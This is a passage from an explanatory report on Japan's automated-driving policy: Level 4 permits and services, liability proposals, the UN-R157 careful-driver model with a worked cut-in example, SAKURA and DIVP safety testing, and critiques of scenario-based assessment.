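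Four out of 18 is consistent with the Digital Agency's finding that many local projects stopped when their trials ended. SIP was already working on this problem in its second phase. NEDO's *自動運転移動サービスの実用化並びに横展開に向けた環境整備* (2020), written by a road-industry foundation and four engineering consultancies, describes longer trials meant to show what a service needs in its early days and how to secure road space for it. The group also planned to produce a manual for other towns.

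An operator applying for a permit may use passenger numbers and comments from an earlier trial of this kind on the same route to support its claim of local benefit. But none of the first Level 4 approvals went to SIP's rural sites. Hyogo Prefecture's *自動運転の現状について* (2023) lists Eiheiji in May 2023, followed in October by Haneda Innovation City (a development near Tokyo's Haneda airport) and a logistics park in Sagamihara.

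Kuzumaki writes that, once SIP's first phase had produced high-definition maps, the natural next step was to add live traffic data. In the second phase, SIP tested sending traffic-light data to vehicles in the Tokyo waterfront area, so that an automated car would not have to rely only on its cameras to read the lights. Bus operators have since used the same kind of data. In the city of Komatsu, for example, a bus receives the timing of the lights along its 4.4 km route. BOLDLY's *The Report of Focusing on social acceptability and stakeholder coordination* (2025) says the bus still runs at Level 2, with the system doing about 85% of the driving on average.

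SIP's influence on the permit law is harder to find. *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, an outline of the reform, justifies it by the fiscal 2022 target that Eiheiji narrowly missed, and cites the 2020 roadmap and a cabinet economic package of November 2021. This is good evidence that the roadmaps set the law's timetable. The link to SIP is weaker. Its trials gave towns and officials experience of running automated vehicles, but METI and MLIT's own project prepared the first service to use the law.

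### Targets and services by late 2026

RoAD to the L4 originally aimed for driverless services in 40 or more places by fiscal 2025. In December 2022 the government raised the goal to about 50 by around fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. Progress was slow at first. In *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024), MLIT acknowledges that approvals had been taking about 11 months and that the specialised process deterred newcomers. It promised clearer forms, support for applicants, online site inspections and wider sharing of past decisions.

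The number of permits is an unreliable measure of progress towards these goals. An operator can add a route in another town to its existing permit if both routes are in the same prefecture, but a single route that crosses a prefectural border needs two permits.

Services have spread beyond quiet rural paths. During the 2025 Osaka-Kansai Expo, Level 4 shuttle buses carried visitors on roads open to ordinary traffic. Many of the larger plans are still ahead. In July 2026 the government invited bus operators, vehicle makers and developers of remote monitoring systems to join driverless public bus trials from fiscal 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026), earlier tests had used small vehicles or kept a driver on board. Bus companies also need to automate the driver's other jobs, such as opening the doors and changing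 the destination display.

Taxis are at a similar stage. The taxi-app company GO, the American developer Waymo and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu have been testing cars in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025. They plan to start a driverless service in 2027 and eventually run about 100 vehicles, but in September 2026 the test cars still had drivers, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. In October, Toyota announced its own plan to launch self-driving taxis with Waymo in 2027, but the companies had not decided where the taxis would run, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*. The British company Wayve planned to begin trials in Tokyo by the end of 2026.

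Automated trucks began commercial runs between the Tokyo and Osaka regions in July 2025. They operate at Level 2, and City-Yuwa Partners gives 2027 as the target for Level 4. The permit system suits these trucks less well than town shuttles because their route crosses several prefectures. The operator needs a permit from each prefecture's commission, and each commission must ask the mayors along the road whether the service benefits their residents.

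### Guidance, and SIP's proposals for new rules

Since 2024 officials have put much of their effort into helping operators use the existing law. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) explains how to fill in the application forms. MLIT's *自動運転移動サービス社会実装・事業化の手引き* (2025), a handbook for towns and companies, was in its second edition by July 2025 and includes examples from places that already have Level 4 approval.

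Officials have also been studying bigger changes. In May 2024 a Digital Agency panel identified priorities for vehicle certification, accident handling and investigation, and liability. An MLIT working group, which included lawyers, engineers and a JAMA representative, took up these issues that October, according to MLIT's *自動運転ワーキンググループ中間とりまとめ概要（案）*.

SIP returned to the subject in its third phase, under the theme Smart Mobility Platform. Some of the work on rules went to BOLDLY, a company that runs automated buses and so has an interest in the result. Its team proposed a code of conduct for everyone affected by automated vehicles. The code would be "soft law", agreed guidance without legal force, so that the parties could revise it as the technology and public opinion changed.

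The team also drew on a mock criminal trial at Meiji University, which examined questions of blame that the 2022 law had left to the courts. In the case, a rider fell from a modified electric kickboard, and an automated car travelling at about 35 km/h braked too late and killed the rider. The defendants were the operator's manager, the supervisor, the vehicle's designer and the person responsible for the permit. BOLDLY concluded that people in such a case could shift responsibility to one another and that a court might take a long time to decide who was responsible. The mock court also had only witness statements and no objective record of the crash.

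A real vehicle would probably have such a record. Japan requires new cars to carry event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. But BOLDLY's comparison of national rules shows that Japan, unlike the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea, does not require a tool for reading the data. The team warned that this could make the data harder to use as evidence. The operating record that the 2019 law requires could not replace it, because that record shows only when the automated system was driving. A court would also need to know what the car did in the seconds before it hit someone.

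## How safety is assessed: SAKURA, DIVP and the international rules

Before MLIT approves a self-driving car, it has to decide whether the car is safe enough. Long test drives on public roads are not enough evidence on their own. Hideaki Sato of Toyota, who wrote the SIP-adus report's chapter on safety assurance, points out that developers do not publish the results, and that officials who audit them struggle to judge whether the driving covered enough situations. A fixed set of tests on a closed track covers too few situations. Japanese officials and carmakers therefore needed a definition of "safe enough" and a way to test against it.

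### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

MLIT's 2018 guidelines define safety to mean that an automated vehicle, within its operating conditions, must not cause any injury accident that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This allows for some crashes. If another driver swerves in front of the vehicle too late for anyone to react, the collision is not preventable and does not count against the system.

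WP.29 adopted the same principle in June 2019 in its framework document on automated vehicles. UN-R157 made it binding for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways. The regulation dates from 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the UN treaty record. The amended text from UNECE, WP.29's parent commission, goes further than the guidelines. The system must not cause any foreseeable and preventable collision, whether or not anyone is hurt, and must avoid any other collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

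Kubota recalls that the 2018 guidelines distilled UN talks then under way, which suggests that Japan and its negotiating partners developed the principle together. Japan's more distinctive contribution was a way to decide what "preventable" means. MLIT, the National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory and JAMA proposed that the system should avoid any crash that a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided. SIP was not one of the proposers, who acted through JASIC, a body that represents Japan in international work on vehicle standards.

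Outside evidence of Japan's role comes from a survey of the field, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which calls the resulting model driver "the Japanese driver model". But other countries helped to write the rules around it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists papers from February 2020 in which Germany explained its requirements for cut-ins, China commented on the tests and the international carmakers' association proposed its own criteria.

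### How the model driver handles a cut-in

An annex to UN-R157 describes the model driver in numbers. It covers three motorway situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals something slower, and the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The model driver can brake but not steer.

In a cut-in, the model driver ignores small sideways movements, since cars normally drift a little within a lane. It perceives a risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that car's lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The model driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds.

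Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at a steady 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. The table shows how much the gap shrinks before the model driver matches the other car's speed.

| Stage | Duration (seconds) | Gap used (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the risk | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 | 4.2 |
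| Brakes building to full force | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Full braking until speeds match | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.18 | 10.0 |

The model driver therefore avoids the crash if the gap is more than about 10 m when the other car leaves its normal position in the lane. With a gap of 8 m, it would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, and the crash would count as unpreventable. Almost two-thirds of the 10 m gap closes before the brakes begin to act. The required gap grows quickly with the difference in speed. If the other car were travelling at 20 km/h, the model driver would need about 24 m.

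The model is only guidance for sorting crashes into preventable and unpreventable ones. The main text of UN-R157 has a separate binding test for cut-ins, which applies when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than:

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a short delay. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. The test applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The 4.5 m and 10 m gaps are not directly comparable, because the binding test measures the gap later in the manoeuvre, when a good system would already have reacted.

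### SAKURA's scenarios

One calculation covers one cut-in, whereas a car on a real motorway will meet an enormous variety of them. SAKURA, METI's project with MLIT, deals with this by measuring ordinary traffic and sorting what happens into scenarios at three levels of detail:

- **Functional:** a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in".
- **Logical:** the same event with a range for each quantity, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the other car moves sideways.
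- **Concrete:** a single value for each quantity, which engineers can run as a test. The cut-in at 60 and 40 km/h with a 10 m gap is a concrete scenario.

The 24 functional scenarios for motorways combine the type of road section with the movements of the automated car and the vehicles around it. Researchers then use the traffic data to estimate how often different speeds and gaps occur, and set the ranges for each from these distributions. Cases within the ranges count as reasonably foreseeable, and researchers use the model driver to divide them into preventable and unpreventable ones. A system passes if it avoids all the preventable ones.

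The method makes the safety principle measurable, but traffic data alone cannot determine where the ranges should end. Someone still has to decide how rare a combination of speed and distance must be before a carmaker may ignore it.

JAMA combined the scenarios and the model driver into a safety evaluation framework for its members. It published the first version in October 2020, four months after the agreement on UN-R157, so the published framework was not the source of the UN rules, although JAMA had already taken part in the talks. Sato chaired the committee behind JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022), so his chapter for SIP-adus describes work he helped lead. The fourth version, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, also includes specifications for a shared scenario database.

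### ISO 34502

The same work went into an international standard. In September 2018, an ISO group led by a Chinese research centre, CATARC, started five projects on test scenarios. Japan, with a German co-leader, led the project on a safety evaluation framework. According to METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), this project used SAKURA's results. JAMA proposed its guidelines to both ISO and the UN expert group on validating automated driving, so that the standard and the regulation would be compatible.

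ISO published the standard, ISO 34502, on 2 November 2022. It sets out a loop of six steps:

1. Set a safety target, such as doing better than a competent driver.
2. Set the range of situations to test, such as the speeds of other vehicles.
3. Find the critical scenarios within that range.
4. Run the tests.
5. Compare the results with the target.
6. If the system falls short, revise it and start again.

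Japan's main technical contribution was to the third step. Engineers divide driving into recognising, judging and operating, and systematically list what could go wrong in each. Sun glare blinding a camera is a recognition failure, for example, while another vehicle cutting in tests the system's judgement. METI says this approach finds the critical scenarios "without omission" while keeping their number manageable.

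ISO 34502 is guidance for carmakers developing a product, so a vehicle does not have to meet it to be legal. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between the car and its user. The standard therefore largely excludes whether a driver can take over safely, which SIP studied at length.

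### What DIVP simulates

SAKURA's traffic scenarios mostly test whether a car responds correctly when it has accurate positions for everything around it. Ordinary simulators give the driving software the exact position of every object, but real sensors fail in glare, rain and darkness. Engineers also cannot schedule heavy rain for a road test.

SIP funded DIVP to fill this gap. The project began at the end of 2018 under Hideo Inoue of the Kanagawa Institute of Technology, with a consortium of universities, sensor makers and software companies. DIVP simulates the light or radio waves that reach each sensor. The team first measured how materials such as road surfaces, paint and clothing reflect visible light, near-infrared light and radar waves. The simulator traces rays from their source to the objects in the scene and back to the sensor, weakening and scattering them as rain or fog would.

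Each sensor needs its own treatment:

- **Camera:** the simulator calculates the spectrum of light that falls on the image chip. It works out the position of the sun from the time, latitude and longitude, so it can reproduce the glare at the end of a tunnel.
- **Radar:** this is the hardest sensor to model. DIVP uses one set of equations for small targets, such as cars and people, and another for large surfaces, such as roads and buildings. Where speed matters more than detail, it uses reflection values calculated in advance.
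- **Lidar:** this sensor measures distance with laser light. The simulator includes the spread of the beam, background sunlight, false points from raindrops and mirror images on wet roads.

The team checked the models by comparing their output with measurements from real sensors. The SIP-adus report describes "high consistency" at night, facing the sun and with rainwater on the glass, but does not quantify the errors. Work on falling snow was still under way.

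The checks on public roads are more informative. In a related SIP project, AD-URBAN, a team led by Kanazawa University drove an automated car in the Tokyo waterfront area on 182 days over three years, covering about 3,213 km in automated mode. In one place, the car's lidar could not detect the white lines because a heat-resistant road coating reflected the laser almost as strongly as the lines did. When DIVP's engineers added the coating's properties to their model, the simulated lidar also failed to detect the lines there. Reproducing a known failure in this way is useful, but easier than predicting a new one.

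Inoue (2024), in *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan*, gives figures for a system that recognises traffic lights:

| Conditions | Public road | DIVP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Rain of a few millimetres an hour | 98.4% | No figure |
| Intense rain | No figure | 86.8% |

The two results for normal weather are close. The result for intense rain can't be checked against a real one, because the test car never drove in such rain. Conditions like these are the reason for having a simulator, but Inoue describes the result as an extrapolation. How much a regulator should trust it depends on the separate measurements of how rain affects the sensors.

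Carmakers and suppliers showed interest. In November 2021, 81 people from 56 companies tried the simulator, and eight companies tested it with their own systems from January 2022. One consortium member, Biprogy, then set up a company, V-Drive Technologies, which began selling the simulator in September 2022.

### Who was responsible for what

SAKURA and DIVP became two halves of one national effort, as the SIP-adus report describes them, but only after the most important international decisions had been made.

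| Work | Who ran or funded it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver proposal | MLIT, its associated laboratory and JAMA | Model driver in UN-R157, June 2020 |
| SAKURA | METI, with MLIT | Traffic scenarios, used in ISO 34502 |
| Safety evaluation framework | JAMA | Method for carmakers, from October 2020 |
| DIVP | SIP until fiscal 2022, METI from fiscal 2023 | Sensor simulator and proposals for shared interfaces |

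In fiscal 2021, SAKURA and DIVP set up a joint task force and steering committee, as JAMA had proposed. UN-R157 was already at least nine months old, so DIVP cannot have supplied the regulation's safety principle or its model driver. Since fiscal 2023, METI has commissioned SAKURA, DIVP and AD-URBAN together, so their recent results are not SIP's achievements alone, although they build on work that SIP funded.

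DIVP contributed to standards for how simulators exchange data. In October 2020 it began a partnership called VIVID with VIVALDI, a German project funded by the federal research ministry. Joint teams worked on scenarios, sensor models, tools and ways to measure whether a simulation is realistic. They took proposals to ASAM, a standards body based in Germany whose formats let companies connect simulation software from different suppliers.

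According to Inoue's chapter in the SIP-adus report, DIVP's work on camera input became part of version 3.0 of ASAM's Open Simulation Interface. ASAM also immediately approved a proposal for version 4.0 based on DIVP's ray tracing, according to Sato's chapter, though an approved proposal is still well short of a finished standard. Such interfaces matter commercially, because a Japanese simulator that could not connect to foreign tools would have few customers abroad, but they do not determine how safe a car has to be.

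### Testing the model driver against people

UN-R157 gives no sources for the values in the Japanese model, although JAMA has published some background to them. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested whether the model behaves like a careful driver when a crash is close. The study used 38 US recordings of cut-ins in which the driver braked and narrowly avoided a collision. In simulation, it removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let the model driver respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

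The Japanese model braked in 34 of the events. It reacted later than the real driver in 27 of those, and the median lag across all 34 was half a second. It also crashed three times, although the real drivers had avoided a crash in every event. Olleja and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's trigger and fixed delay. The model starts braking 1.15 seconds after the other car has moved 0.375 m sideways, however fast that car is moving across. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly.

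They also tested a second model, which European researchers developed and UN negotiators later added to the regulation. It predicts the paths of both cars, slows gently if they might conflict and brakes harder if a crash is imminent. This model avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. It also once braked for a car two lanes away.

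If the model driver reacts too slowly, the safety test becomes too easy, because some crashes that ordinary people avoid will count as unpreventable. If it reacts too quickly, the test may hold a system to a standard that no person could meet.

The sample was small and came from one country, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. Choosing near-crashes also favours the human drivers, since they had all avoided a collision. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, because only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes. They believe their drivers were closer to average, or even below average, than to "competent and careful", which would make the Japanese model's delays harder to defend. The finding is serious for cut-ins, but the study did not test the model's other two situations. The binding cut-in test and the general duty to avoid collisions limit the harm a lenient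 model can cause.

### Objections to testing by scenario

According to *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the Changing Lanes newsletter, self-driving car safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks a careful driver slows down near a busy school before any child runs out. A test that begins when the child appears would miss this precaution. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly criticise virtual scenario tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and not assessing driving as a whole.

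UN-R157 partly addresses this by requiring "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and vehicles that cut in. But the annex on the Japanese model quantifies only the emergency response, and a test for caution is much harder to write. Britain uses a similar benchmark, the "careful and competent" driver, but research for its Department for Transport (DfT) found that people in the sector lacked a clear definition of it.

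The other difficulty is coverage, because METI's claim to derive scenarios "without omission" can hold only for the factors that engineers have thought to include. The 2023 survey of driver models argues that many unsafe real-world situations remain unidentified and that there is no obvious point at which to stop testing. Passing a long list of scenarios is therefore good evidence that a system can handle known dangers, but weaker evidence that it can handle others.

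Supporters of scenario testing reply that the list of scenarios can grow. DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, treats reports from vehicles in service as a source of new scenarios. Inoue describes similar work in Japan, where researchers collect camera recordings of near misses from ordinary trucks and use them to build simulations. This improves the tests over time, but some of the new scenarios will come from dangers that road users have already faced.

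### From motorways to city streets

Motorways are the simplest case, because they have no crossings, cyclists or oncoming traffic. The Level 4 buses and taxis now entering service need tests for all three, but ISO 34502 does not cover ordinary streets.

By November 2024, SAKURA, DIVP and AD-URBAN had a draft framework for assessing safety in towns and were trying it out with real Level 4 projects. In this framework, DIVP first simulates what the sensors would detect in a given scene. A faster simulator then tests how the vehicle drives with that imperfect information. In one case, a simulated vehicle stopped at a junction and stayed there because it could not distinguish a crossing car from the shadow of a building.

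The team also modelled a bus and its cameras for a planned service in Kashiwanoha, near Tokyo. At one junction, a street tree hid a cyclist from the camera until the bus was very close. A camera mounted high on the bus detected children early as they ran out from behind parked trucks, but the software sometimes confused children with roadside poles. Developers can use such results to move a sensor or exclude a junction from the operating conditions. The plan for fiscal 2025 was to apply the safety evaluation from another trial, in the city of Shiojiri, at five more sites.

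International rule-makers at WP.29 have also moved beyond lane keeping and have been working on requirements for automated driving systems in general, combining simulation with tests on tracks and public roads. According to DGITM, this work and the European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles both broadly aim to cover as many foreseeable situations as possible, learn from vehicles in service, and require physical or virtual tests of about ten essential scenarios common to every use.
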